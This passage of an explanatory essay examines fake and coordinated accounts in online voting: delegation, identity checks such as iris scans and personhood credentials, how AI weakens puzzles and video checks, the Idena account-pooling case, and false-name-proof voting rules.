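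Public delegations could still help people notice fakes. In a local branch, C could look through her supporters and ask who the fifty strangers are. Organisers could look for accounts that joined in the same week and delegated within the same hour. But a delegate who signs up her friends at a meeting would produce the same pattern and come under suspicion, like the Romanian climate project whose new donors looked like fakes to Gitcoin.

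The closest thing to a test is DuPont's study of votes instead of delegations. It covered about 7.2 million votes cast by members of roughly 35,000 DAOs between July 2020 and February 2023 on Snapshot, a website where DAOs vote. A neural network turned each voter's behaviour into a list of numbers, and a second program grouped voters with similar numbers. Merging each group into one voter shrank the voting network by 2–5%.

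DuPont defines a Sybil as a cluster of very similar anonymous voters, which would include real people who agree with each other, so its result is not an estimate of how many voters were fake. DuPont tested the method by planting a single artificial fake voter in the data, which gives little evidence of how many real fakes the method misses or how many honest voters it merges.

DuPont also gives a reason to doubt that delegation links would do better. Methods that trace links between accounts fail on an account with only one link, because a single link reveals almost nothing about the account's owner, and DuPont assumes that most fakes have only one. A fake that only delegates has exactly one link, and it casts no votes for a method based on voting behaviour to examine.

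### Real delegations can dilute fakes

A better argument for delegation is that it brings honest votes back into the count. Suppose there are 100 accounts, of which 20 are fakes that always vote, 30 are real people who vote, and 50 are real people who don't. The fakes cast 20 of the 50 votes, or 40%. If the 50 absent members delegate to real voters who share their views, the fakes cast 20 of 100 votes, or 20%.

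Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, for questions whose answers lie on a line, such as the size of a budget. Their voting rule adds votes for the status quo, with the aim that fake accounts can neither push through a change that honest voters don't want nor block one that they all want. If half of all accounts belong to honest people who don't vote, and the honest people who do vote are a random sample, the rule can meet this aim as long as fewer than a sixth of accounts are fake. If the absent voters delegate, the limit rises to a third, the same as if everyone voted.

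The result assumes that each absent voter delegates to the active voter whose position is nearest to their own. Under this assumption, a fake account can collect delegations from real voters only by taking a position close to theirs and voting that way. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be unrealistic and leave other patterns of delegation to future work.

If the 50 absent members delegate at random, the benefit disappears. Their votes would split between fake and real voters in the same proportion as the active accounts, so the fakes would receive 20 and again cast 40% of the votes. The optimistic and pessimistic models therefore differ mainly in how much delegators know about their delegates. The optimistic model better fits people who delegate to a colleague or neighbour, and the pessimistic one people who choose from a list of unfamiliar addresses.

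### Models without a field record

Studies of the Pirate Party, Google and delegation in DAOs do not report a measured Sybil attack on liquid democracy. Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier research on outsiders who rig liquid democracy votes by control or bribery. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, their paper, studies an outsider who can redirect a few existing delegations but creates no accounts. In the ten-member vote, redirecting B's delegation from C to E would also move A's vote, turning the 4 to 4 tie into a defeat by 6 to 2. If every voter names one delegate and supports one candidate, a computer can efficiently determine whether the outsider's budget is enough to change the winner. With several delegates or candidates per voter, the problem is computationally hard in general. These results are theorems about possible manipulation and do not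 measure how often it happens.

Fake accounts are much better documented in quadratic funding than in liquid democracy. Gitcoin's flags were unreliable, but they came from real rounds with open registration, where an extra account could bring in money. Liquid democracy has rarely been used under both of those conditions, so the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that an open system with one vote per account would be safe.

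Arithmetic shows that fifty fake delegators add fifty votes and that a cap on accounts fails. Estimating how many real votes the fakes can attract requires data, because that depends on how people choose delegates. Researchers could study this now. Blockchains publicly record when each delegation took place, and *Resilient Liquid Democracy* proposes using these records to estimate the strength of herding. The estimate would show how much an early lead helps a delegate, but not whether real people created that lead.

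## Ways of checking that each account is one person

Voters can rely on a delegate's lead, or on any other count of accounts, only if each account is tied to one person. Siddarth and colleagues say this requires an act that a person can easily perform once but not twice, and that a computer can't easily imitate. Examples are standing in a hall at noon and having one's irises photographed. The table lists the main methods.

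| Method | What the person provides | Who checks it | What the voting system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official register or digital wallet | ID document or number | a state agency | a name, or only that the voter is eligible |
| Gathering in person | presence at a set time | organisers and observers | that the voter attended |
| Vouching and social graphs | links to existing members, sometimes a video | members, jurors or software | that the account passed, and sometimes who vouched for it |
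| Iris scan | images of the eyes and face | a company's scanner and database | a code that works only for that vote |
| Score | links to other accounts, transaction history | software | a number for each wallet |
| Personhood credential | whatever the issuer asks for | the issuer | a pseudonym that works only for that service |

All of these methods are meant to ensure that each account belongs to a real person and that nobody has two. They differ in how many eligible people they shut out, and none can prove that the owner of an account decides how it votes.

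### Registers and digital wallets

The obvious starting point for a vote on local matters is an existing list, such as an electoral roll. Officials have checked its entries against documents, so invented people and duplicates should be rare if the officials are honest. The list leaves out anyone the state has not registered, and it covers only one country. Somebody with two passports appears on two countries' registers, so a worldwide vote that accepts any passport gives that person two accounts.

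An identity check can reveal more about voters than the vote requires. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that Estonia's national ID card, which citizens use to sign contracts online, is not designed to hide which cardholder is acting. A digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents on a phone, can disclose less, and the European Union is developing wallets of this kind. But proving eligibility to vote is harder than proving age, because organisers must be able to detect when the same person proves their eligibility twice. The wallet therefore has to produce a code that stays the same each time a person uses it within one vote. Otherwise, the organisers would have to collect names.

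### Gathering in one place

Ford's gatherings, known as pseudonym parties, require no identity documents. Organisers close the doors of every hall at the same announced time, so nobody can attend two, and hand out the tokens as people leave. Each hall needs observers whom people at the other halls trust.

In-person ceremonies are hard to attend for people who are ill, live far away, or have to work that day. If tokens last a year, anyone who misses the ceremony loses a year of votes. Siddarth and colleagues list such ceremonies as a physical barrier to entry, alongside financial and technical barriers.

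The simplest way for an attacker to get extra tokens is to pay people to attend and hand theirs over. If each person charges $50 for the afternoon, a thousand tokens cost $50,000, while a thousand accounts that can pass an American text-message check cost $260.

### Vouching and social graphs

BrightID asks people to connect with others they know, and software searches the resulting network for accounts that look like duplicates. Proof of Humanity asks each applicant to submit a video, pay a deposit and find an existing member to vouch for them. Anyone can challenge an entry, and jurors from Kleros, a blockchain service for settling disputes, decide the case. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) compares existing systems and lists BrightID as free and Proof of Humanity as paid.

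Neither system requires official identity documents, but both require a new user to know an existing member. If nobody in a village knows a member, the villagers' accounts form an isolated cluster, as a group of fake accounts would. Rules loose enough to admit the villagers will also admit some fake accounts.

How well vouching works depends on what a dishonest voucher stands to lose. A system can expel members along with the fakes they vouched for, which deters lying but also makes honest members wary of vouching for anyone they don't know well. Keeping a record of members can also compromise their privacy. Siddarth and colleagues' criteria include plausible deniability, the ability to deny convincingly that an identity is one's own, which people lose when their faces appear in a public register.

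### Iris scans and World ID

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, photographs a person's face and irises with a spherical scanner called the Orb to confirm that they are a unique human, then issues them a World ID, according to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. In July 2026 the network had more than 39 million members, but Orbs had verified only a little over 18 million of them, Unchained (2026) reported. There was a similar gap in April 2025, when World had issued 26.1 million IDs and verified 12.35 million people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. Each organisation that uses World ID chooses which level of verification to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A vote that accepted any World ID would be open to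 more than 20 million accounts that no Orb has verified.

Iris-matching software can wrongly refuse newcomers whose irises resemble those of somebody already enrolled, or it can fail to recognise a person who comes back for a second ID.

Iris scanning can wrongly refuse a new member whose iris appears to match an existing member's. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, compared 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East and found a false match rate below 1 in 200 billion. But each new member must be compared with every existing member, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the membership. Enrolling 18 million people takes 162 trillion comparisons, which at that rate would produce up to 810 false matches. Enrolling 8 billion people would produce up to 160 million. A stricter setting reduces these errors but makes the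 software miss more people who try to register again.

NIST, the American standards agency, measured those misses in 2018. With matchers set to wrongly flag one newcomer in a thousand, two of the leading systems missed about one returning person in 120. At that rate, if all 18 million people came back for a second ID, about 150,000 would get one. The test predates World's launch in 2023, so it doesn't measure the Orb's own record.

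World keeps a signed copy of the Orb's face image on the user's phone and compares it with a live selfie to confirm that the person using an ID is the person who enrolled. In its product for Zoom calls, which became generally available to business customers in October 2026, the software also compares both with the video feed. One check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend it to 30 days. This face check makes it harder to use a bought ID without its owner, but it doesn't prevent the owner from sitting in front of the camera and voting as the buyer asks.

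Regulators have mostly objected to how World gets people to enrol. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered its companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there, because they had obtained consent by offering free tokens. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds in October 2025. Torpey also lists action by Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. These rulings don't address whether the scan works, but they matter to anyone planning a vote, because people can't enrol where a regulator has stopped the scanning. Deleting the records could also weaken the check, because the software can't recognise a returning person without some data from their first scan.

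### Scores from many weak signals

Gitcoin Passport, now called Human Passport, adds up many weak proofs into a score, and organisers can refuse any wallet that scores below a threshold they set. It requires no documents, travel or scans, so it is the easiest of these checks for people with a long online history.

A passing account costs as much as the cheapest set of signals that reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 points, five kinds of link are worth 10 points each, and an attacker can buy them for $0.26, $1, $2, $10 and $50. She can pass by buying the two cheapest for $1.26, so the other three do nothing to stop her. An honest newcomer with only one link fails. Raising the threshold to 40 points raises the attacker's cost to $13.26 per account, but it also shuts out every honest person with fewer than four links. The system must also count each link only once, because otherwise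 one old GitHub account could support a thousand wallets.

### Personhood credentials

The methods so far don't specify how the checker passes its results to the vote. If it sends a list of names or wallets, it can later connect them with ballots. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, digital certificates that let people prove to a website that they are real without disclosing anything else. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. People appear to each service under a different pseudonym, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the issuers and services pool their records.

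A standard way to achieve this works as follows.

1. The person shows the issuer some evidence, such as a passport or an iris. Their phone creates a secret number s, and the issuer adds a scrambled form of s to a public list.
2. When the person votes, the phone computes a code H(s, v), where v is the name of the vote and H is a function that is practically impossible to reverse.
3. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything more. The statement here is that the code comes from a secret on the issuer's list.
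4. The voting system checks the proof and rejects any code it has already received.

A person produces the same code every time within one vote, so a second ballot fails. The next vote has a different v, which changes the code, and nobody can link the two codes.

A DAO could also use one v for all its votes, which gives each member a lasting pseudonym. This suits liquid democracy, because voters could follow a delegate's record, and a delegate who betrayed them could not rejoin under a new pseudonym. The drawback is that anyone can follow a member's votes within that DAO, and one mistake could link the whole record to the member's real name.

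Adler and colleagues want several issuers of credentials, so that no government or company can decide alone who counts as a person. This works for a social network, which can tolerate somebody having five accounts, but it is awkward for a vote. Suppose a vote accepts credentials from five issuers, and 100 of its 1,000 voters collect all five while the rest have one each. Those 100 people, a tenth of the electorate, then cast 500 of the 1,400 votes, or 36%. To ensure one vote per person, organisers have to accept only one issuer or detect people who hold credentials from several, which means linking credentials that the design is supposed to keep separate.

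People can also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand the account over to a bot, to appear wherever a service doesn't limit what one credential can do. They propose expiry dates and regular re-authentication, which limit how long a sold credential works unless the seller keeps renewing it.

### What AI does to the checks

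Adler and colleagues based their case for personhood credentials on AI's inability, as of 2024, to pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography. AI has since become much better at mathematics, so a credential system now needs a plan for replacing its cryptography and reissuing credentials quickly. Gatherings and in-person scans have held up better than checks on a screen because AI cannot pass for a person offline.

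Of these checks, puzzles have weakened the most. Ide and Sharma's 2025 review covers research on CAPTCHAs, which ask website visitors to read distorted letters or pick out pictures. Most modern methods of breaking them succeed more than half the time, and some always do. One study found that bots were faster and more accurate than people, and in another only 48.5% of people passed on the first try. The studies used different puzzles, but together they suggest that CAPTCHAs now annoy voters more than they hinder attackers. Where software fails, people will solve the puzzle for a bot for a fraction of a cent. Idena also used puzzles to test its members.

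Remote document checks usually rely on a photograph. Login.gov, the American government's sign-in service, asks for a picture of a driving licence or state ID, and many companies also ask for a selfie. Image generators can now produce both. Faking them used to take some skill for each applicant, but each additional fake now takes little more than generating another picture. Comparing the details with the records of the agency that issued the document is a stronger check. Adler and colleagues mention an American service that does this, but it doesn't compare the applicant's face with the photograph on file.

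Video is no longer a reliable safeguard against forged photographs. Ide and Sharma cite a study in which people judged whether video clips with sound were real or faked and were right 65.64% of the time. If reviewers were equally good with real and faked clips, they would admit about a third of the fakes and reject a third of the honest applicants. Live calls can be faked too. World advertises its Zoom product with the case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup, who transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Proof of Humanity's video is now weaker evidence than it was, so the system relies more on the person who vouches for the applicant.

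AI could gradually make scores based on a wallet's history less reliable. Adler and colleagues expected that AI agents might in time imitate how real people behave online. An attacker who once needed staff to make a thousand wallets look as if real people used them could then use software instead.

### How much should an account cost?

*TwoStepDemocracy*, a prototype for managing shared software by Verlaan and Pouwelse (2026), in *TwoStepDemocracy*, attaches votes to identities that are costly to create. It keeps voting separate from funding, so that money "never buys more voting power". That holds only while an extra identity costs more than its vote is worth. *Concave is the New Linear* applies the same test to identity checks in DAOs: they help only if acquiring the credentials costs more than capturing the vote would bring in. If G is the gain, n the number of accounts the attacker needs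 and p the price of each, the attack pays when

G > n × p.

Take a small grant round with quadratic funding and a pool of $10,000. Fifty honest projects have 20 donors each, who all give $1. Each project's full top-up is 20² − 20 = $380, or $19,000 in total, so the pool covers about half of it and each project gets $200. An attacker now enters a sham project with n fake donors who also give $1, which she gets back. Her share of the pool is

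$10,000 × (n² − n) / (19,000 + n² − n).

Her gain per account is highest at about 138 accounts, which bring in roughly $5,000, or $36 each. If an account costs more than $36, she can't profit with any number of them. Passing a text-message check for all 138 accounts costs about $36 in total at the American price.

Detection lowers the price per account needed to deter fraud. If the organisers catch such a project three times out of four and withhold the money, her expected gain falls to a quarter, and $9 per account is enough to deter her. A modest check, combined with an audit of the biggest winners and a short delay before payment, may therefore be adequate for a round of this size.

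Suppose a DAO has a treasury of $100 million and 5,000 people vote, each with one vote. An attacker who wants to pay herself the treasury needs 5,001 accounts to outvote them, so the attack is profitable if an account costs less than about $20,000. If the DAO uses quadratic voting and honest members spread 100 free credits over ten questions, she needs only 1,582 accounts, because she can put all of each account's credits on one question. Each account is then worth up to $63,000 to her. Many DAOs delay decisions before they take effect, which gives members time to react. But even if the delay stops her nine times out of ten, an account is still worth about $2,000 to her with one vote per account.

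No identity check can push the price that high, because real people will sell for less. The attacker would need 5,000 of the 18 million people with verified World IDs, or one in 3,600, to rent out a vote. At $1,000 each, that comes to $5 million to attack a treasury of $100 million. *Concave is the New Linear* gives no prices for credentials but predicts that attackers will buy them for far less than a large treasury is worth.

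An identity check can also strengthen the square-root rule for token balances. In the study's replay of votes on Uniswap, the split attack cost $74,900, or about 29 cents in fees per wallet. In its model, the total rises with the square root of the cost per wallet, so adding a text-message check at $0.26 per wallet would raise the total to about $103,000. If every wallet needed a credential that sold for $100, the attacker would buy about 7,000 of them, put more tokens in each wallet and pay about $1.4 million. That is a large improvement, but still less than half a percent of the cost under token-weighted voting.

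### What strict checks cost everyone else

Shutting out one opponent of a proposal moves the margin as much as adding one fake supporter, but a strict identity check turns away supporters too. If 600 opponents and 400 supporters fail the check or refuse to take it, the margin shifts by 200 votes in the proposal's favour. If the 1,000 are evenly split, the margin stays the same, though they still have no say. Organisers can rarely tell how a check has affected the margin, because they don't know how the missing people would have voted.

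Relying on an issuer brings its own risk. Spain's data protection regulator fined Yoti, a company that sells digital identity checks, €950,000 over its handling of biometric data. Yoti said it would stop offering its app in Spain on 10 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Existing users could keep the app but would get no updates, although an appeal might reverse the decision. A Spanish association that relied on the app for its elections would have had to find another way to register new members. Siddarth and colleagues argue that a system isn't decentralised if one organisation decides who can write to its register, even if the register is on a blockchain. Ide and Sharma class World ID as decentralised but name World as its issuer, so World ID doesn't seem to meet that test.

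Advocates such as Adler and colleagues reply that institutions overwhelmed by convincing bots will otherwise fall back on something worse, systems that link people's legal identities to everything they do online. They cite a Chinese proposal of this kind. They say a credential that proves only personhood would avoid this, but concede that websites could still track browsers and that a government might force services to hand over records. Their paper doesn't favour any particular system, but two of its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World. Torpey remarks that OpenAI makes fake video easier to produce while World sells a way to prove one isn't fake. He also reports that some of the first firms to try the Zoom product, or their crypto arms, had invested in World's token, which makes their interest weaker evidence of demand.

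World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, says people understand that they don't have to hand their photos to anyone at the company, and points to its open-source code. Ide and Sharma's interviews with 23 people suggest that such assurances don't remove every concern. Participants worried about unknown risks, and their willingness to enrol depended on what data they had to give and whether the issuer was a government or a company. They also suggested periodic biometric checks and credentials that expire, which would make credentials harder to pass on but more of a nuisance to keep. The sample is too small to show how common these views are. The participants also weren't in the situation Torpey describes, in which an employer installs an Orb at the office and staff may find it hard to refuse.

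Almost all the systems that Siddarth and colleagues reviewed pay members a regular income in cryptocurrency, partly so that keeping a membership is worth more than selling it. Such payments might also overcome people's reluctance to enrol, but they may be unlawful where a check involves biometric data. The Kenyan and Philippine rulings went against World because its payments made consent invalid. Payments may not prevent sales either. Members of Duniter, a French project, received a daily income that its community roughly valued at $30 a month in 2020. Nobody would sell such a membership for less than that, but a buyer who also collects the income can pay the owner with it and get the vote for free.

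## Idena: verified people whose accounts others controlled

Organisers collected other people's income in a similar way on Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal reward. Ohlhaver and colleagues traced its history up to a crisis in May 2022. By then, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. As far as anyone could tell, a real person had passed the identity test for each of these accounts.

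### Six puzzles in two minutes

Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's members take a test at the same time. Each has two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, called flips. A flip shows the same four pictures in two different orders, and the member picks the order that tells a story. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) reproduces one in which somebody mixes flour with other ingredients and fries the dough to make pancakes. Members make the flips from random pairs of words, and an answer counts as correct if at least two thirds of those who judge the flip agree on it.

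The puzzles are meant to stop bots, and the shared deadline is meant to stop people from passing twice. The deadline meets Douceur's condition that everyone be tested simultaneously. People also differ less in mental ability than in computing power, so testing their minds comes closer to his condition that they have equal resources. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that a few quick members could manage two accounts and very few could manage three, but this estimate is based on anecdotes.

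The test also excludes some people. It now takes place at 15:00 UTC, which is midnight in Tokyo. According to Idena's *FAQ*, people whose disabilities prevent them from solving picture puzzles cannot join for now.

Idena locked 20% of everything an account earned to discourage members from selling their accounts. The owner could withdraw this stake only by closing the account. If an account had earned $500, $100 would be locked. A buyer would get a copy of the account's private key, but the seller might keep one too, and could close the account the next day and take the $100. The buyer would also have to find somebody to pass the test in every round.

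The stake protects an account only if its owner has the key. If an organiser sets up the account and hires a person to solve the puzzles, that person can't close it, because they have never seen the key.

### From hidden pools to delegation

Idena grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months. During that time, some wallets began sending their rewards to a shared address, from which the money went to cryptocurrency exchanges and never came back. Modified versions of Idena's software hid the private key from the person taking the test. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the test for payment in local currency or recruited others to do so. If all 500 accounts had a vote, this operator controlled about 8% of the votes.

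The business was profitable because Idena paid everyone the same, wherever they lived. From January 2020 to May 2022, the median reward was $14 per round, for roughly 15 minutes of work. At the median wage, 15 minutes of work cost about 55 cents in Russia and 18 cents in Indonesia, though nobody knows what the operators actually paid. Idena had expected the tight deadline to protect it from operators hiring people this way, and its FAQ still suggests that hired workers might prefer to validate their own accounts. To do that, however, a worker had to know that Idena existed, run its software and turn its tokens into cash.

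Operators replied that they were providing a service. They kept the software running, avoided penalties and exchanged the tokens. Some people came back to them after learning how Idena worked. A family that lets one member manage everyone's accounts produces the same transactions as an operator who exploits strangers. Idena tried to alert hired workers by putting its web address on the puzzles, but this had little effect.

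In March 2021 Idena introduced delegation to bring the pools into the open. Until then, each account needed its own node, a computer that helps run the blockchain, to earn its full rewards, but now a pool could run one node for all its members. The operator received 80% of the members' rewards and could close their accounts and take their stakes, but did not need their private keys. Unlike delegation in a liquid democracy, this arrangement did not pass on members' votes, and a pool had one vote however many accounts it contained.

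Delegation made pools visible, but it also made them cheaper to run. If each account earns c from the test and m from running a node, its puzzle-solver costs t and a node costs n, a pool of a accounts used to make a profit of

a(c + m − t − n).

With delegation, it made

a(c + m − t) − n.

Idena's *IIP-5* (2022), a proposal to change the rewards, gives the cost of renting a server for a node as $7 to $10 a month. A pool of 500 accounts would therefore have cut its server bill from at least $3,500 a month to $10 or less.

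### The crisis of May 2022

Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts that belonged to no pool fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%. The number of solo accounts hardly changed, so most of the growth came from new accounts that joined large pools. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. The table shows the figures for 7 May, and those for small pools are calculated from the others.

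| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo accounts | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Large pools | 61% | 70% | 2% |

The pools had gained control of the income but not the votes. The 23 operators made up less than 0.6% of the network's separate entities, counting each pool or linked group of pools as one. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards. They quickly sold their tokens, which lowered the price, and solo members talked about leaving.

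Members also worried that pools would release their accounts to gain votes. By the figures above, the 23 operators would have held about 57% of the votes if they had released all their accounts and given each one a node. That would have been enough to block any change to the rules, because changes needed a supermajority. Servers for roughly 6,000 nodes would have cost at least $42,000 a month. Idena also made released accounts wait at least two full rounds before they could vote, which would have given the other members time to split off. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no operator try this.

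### How the researchers identified the operators

Ohlhaver and colleagues manually examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operator held members' private keys, such as many accounts joining or closing at once, or members handing over rewards they had earned before joining. They also checked whether operators kept the rewards and took the stakes of closed accounts. All 31 pools showed signs of outside control, with minor exceptions. Treating pools that sent each other money as one operator reduced the 31 pools to 23 operators.

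Delegation itself sent rewards to the operator and let the operator take stakes, so these don't prove that anyone else had a member's key. The timing of delegations and transfers of earlier earnings is stronger evidence, because each member's account has to authorise its own. When hundreds of accounts do these things in quick succession, one person probably controls them all.

Control of the keys does not show whether the members were hired workers who did not understand what they had given up or customers who trusted someone to look after their accounts. Two operators, one Russian and one Indonesian, who controlled about 14% of all accounts, admitted to paying people. For the other 26%, the evidence of puppeteering is mainly circumstantial. Large pools grew much faster than family-sized ones, and the researchers found no advertisements for a key-keeping service and no complaints from cheated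 customers. But they did not search the community's chat channels systematically, and customers in Russia or Indonesia may have complained elsewhere.

Outside control could also have exceeded 40%. The researchers did not examine another 84 medium-sized pools, which held 21.5% of accounts and had low balances like those of the big pools. An operator could have left accounts outside any pool, where they looked like independent members. Some cases are also hard to classify. The operator of one Egyptian pool posted images of children taking part, but some of the pool's rewards flowed back to members, and nobody established whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

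Mikhail Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Paula Berman hold its token. Puja Ohlhaver holds none and received no payment for the paper. As the founder, Nikulin had little reason to exaggerate how many accounts others controlled, and anyone can check the transactions. He had more of a stake in believing that the test kept bots out, and the paper gives much less evidence for that than for the pools.

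### Bots, and people who act on instruction

According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, Idena largely kept out bots and duplicates, which is formal (*de jure*) Sybil resistance, but not people who act like bots, which resistance in practice (*de facto*) also requires.

The researchers treat the second problem as inseparable from collusion because people's beliefs and wishes depend on whom they talk to and trade with. A puppet's choices follow those of a better-informed person, but members of a coalition also influence each other. Since influence comes in degrees, the researchers see no clear line between a puppet, a loyal follower and a partner in a deal.

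They do draw a line when they classify Idena's pools, however, by asking whether an outsider holds the key and whether the member can hold that outsider to account. The first question has a definite answer, even if an observer can't always find it. Ford likewise lists coercion and fakery as separate threats. The difference matters because partners in a vote-trading deal still cast their own ballots and can break their promises, while a hired worker who has never seen the key can't.

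The two problems also have different remedies. Letting voters secretly change their ballots undermines a deal to sell votes, but it doesn't stop a buyer who holds the voter's key. A face check hinders that buyer but not a deal with a voter who keeps their own key. The researchers' claim holds for detection, because it's often impossible to tell from public records which arrangement produced a set of transactions, but that doesn't mean the two problems are the same or need the same solution.

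Idena gave each pool one vote, whether it was a family or a puppeteer's accounts, so nobody had to tell the two apart. Voting rules that discount coordinated accounts apply the same idea more generally.

### Rewards, delegation or the test?

Delegation can't have started the puppeteering, because the Russian pool and the modified software came first. Delegation probably made the puppeteering grow faster by cutting the cost of each extra account. Nobody knows by how much, because the researchers did not measure the pools before March 2021, and a hidden operator may already have controlled some of the accounts that later joined pools.

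The rewards were the more basic cause. Operators gave up their votes in exchange for cheaper nodes, which suggests that they wanted money. Because the payments were equal but people's wages were very unequal, operators could also profit at low token prices. Even when the reward fell to about $2 a round, it was enough to pay people at market rates in Russia or Indonesia.

If people only have to pass a check once, they can then sell the verified account, and Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports of people selling World IDs. According to their paper, Idena's stake and repeated tests discouraged such sales, so organisers paid people for their time instead.

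Running Idena's test with two groups, one with rewards and one with only a vote, would help to separate these causes. If large pools appeared only in the first group, the rewards would be the cause. The unpaid group would probably be much smaller, though, since few people would solve puzzles every few weeks for nothing. Pools might also appear there only when a valuable vote came up, because votes that control a treasury can replace the rewards as a reason to hire people. At the median Indonesian wage, hiring 1,000 people for three 15-minute tests would cost $540, plus the expense of finding them.

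Ohlhaver and colleagues had no such comparison. The Pirate Party and Google ran votes without paying anyone, and researchers did not report puppeteering there. But each had its own list of members, and its votes were worth little to outsiders.

### The move to staking

Solo members still had most of the votes, so they could change the rules. In March, before the crisis came to a head, Idena's *IIP-4* (2022) proposed paying part of the rewards according to an account's stake. Members could now add to their stakes, and an account's share of these rewards was proportional to its stake raised to the power 0.9. The stake did not affect voting power. The network voted for the change on 29 August, according to a press release on AlexaBlockchain, *IDENA's Quadratic staking brings higher returns for smaller investors* (2022). IIP-5, from July, extended the formula to the rewards for running nodes.

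The change was meant to reduce the earnings of accounts with no savings in them. Operators had been cashing out, so their accounts held only the compulsory stakes. In Idena's simulation of one round, solo members' share of the node rewards rose from 6% to 22%, while the share paid directly to pools of more than 50 accounts fell from 47% to 32%. The simulation kept everyone's stake fixed, although the change was supposed to make people add to their stakes, which operators could do too.

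Operators also still gained by splitting their stake. Dividing a stake equally among n accounts multiplies its weight by n^0.1, so 1,000 accounts double the weight. A square-root rule would have made it 32 times as large, and Idena rejected that rule because it would have favoured the owners of large pools. The compromise left incomes unequal. In Idena's own example, a member with 100,000 tokens staked earns about 500 times as much per round as one with 100.

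One large network of pools died out after IIP-5, and the Indonesian pool closed after two later reforms. The timing fits the view that rewards had sustained the pools, although the fall in the token's price may also have contributed. The whole network also seems to have shrunk. A later proposal, *IIP-9*, aimed to save members time "when the network is not big enough", and set fortnightly tests for networks of between 291 and 5,845 identities. A description of the project on Karma calls its identities "puppet-resistant", but Ohlhaver and colleagues left their account of the staking experiment to a later essay.

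### Can AI solve the puzzles?

Plesner and colleagues tested AI models on 11,674 flips from Idena's early rounds. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo working from written descriptions of the pictures, solved 77.9%, and a combination of 15 models solved 85.2%, while people had solved 95.3%. Idena requires a score of at least 60% in each two-minute session and 75% over the last ten sessions. A newcomer has no earlier scores, so by these rules they need five right answers out of six. The table shows how often each solver would get at least five right if every puzzle were equally hard and mistakes were independent.

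| Solver | Flips solved | Chance of five or more right out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 11% |
| Best single model | 77.9% | 60% |
| 15 models combined | 85.2% | 78% |
| People | 95.3% | 97% |

A newcomer must also score 75% in a longer, later session, but the models would have half an hour to complete it. Plesner and colleagues conclude that relying on flips for security might be a mistake.

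The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI, a research group, scores Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, at 155 on its general capability index, compared with 146 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The index does not test flips, and there seems to be no published test of 2026 models on them. But a combination of older models could already pass most of the time, so current models very probably can too.

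Idena has tried to make the puzzles harder for software. It hides half of each flip's pictures from the public record so that nobody can easily collect them to train a model, and in August 2022 it began adding visual noise to the images. Plesner and colleagues used flips from before this change, and the noise might have lowered the models' scores. Hiding old puzzles does little to stop a general-purpose model that doesn't need to train on them.

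If software can pass Idena's test, a puppeteer no longer needs to hire people and can run a thousand accounts at once despite the two-minute limit. The puppeteer would still need invitations, which members can issue only one or two at a time, and a node for each account that votes.

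## Voting rules that tolerate some fake or coordinated accounts

No identity check keeps out every fake or bought account, and a test that software can pass keeps out very few. Designers of a voting system can instead accept that some will get in, and choose a way of counting votes that limits the damage.

### When extra accounts cost nothing

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes under other names. Majority rule fails this test because a voter on the losing side of a close vote can reverse the result by voting from a few more accounts. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies which rules pass, among those that choose an outcome based only on voters' rankings of the options and possibly chance. The rules must also treat all options alike and never leave a voter better off for not voting.

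Every rule that meets these conditions is close to a lottery. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random, and if every ballot ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the ballots disagree, the rule flips a coin between the two.

Suppose there are only two options, A and B. If each gets one vote, a rule that treats them alike must give each a 50% chance. If a second vote for A raised A's chance, A's only supporter could open another account and cast it. A rule that removes this incentive therefore can't give A more than a 50% chance at 2 to 1, and the same reasoning applies at 3 to 1. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that even 100 votes to 1 leads to a coin flip. A can be certain to win only if nobody votes for B.

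With more than two options, one can win even though every voter prefers another. Suppose the tenants are choosing a colour for their hallway, and they all prefer red to green but disagree about red against blue and about blue against green. Green wins at least one time in six, because a third of the draws pair it with blue and end in a coin flip.

### A price on each extra vote

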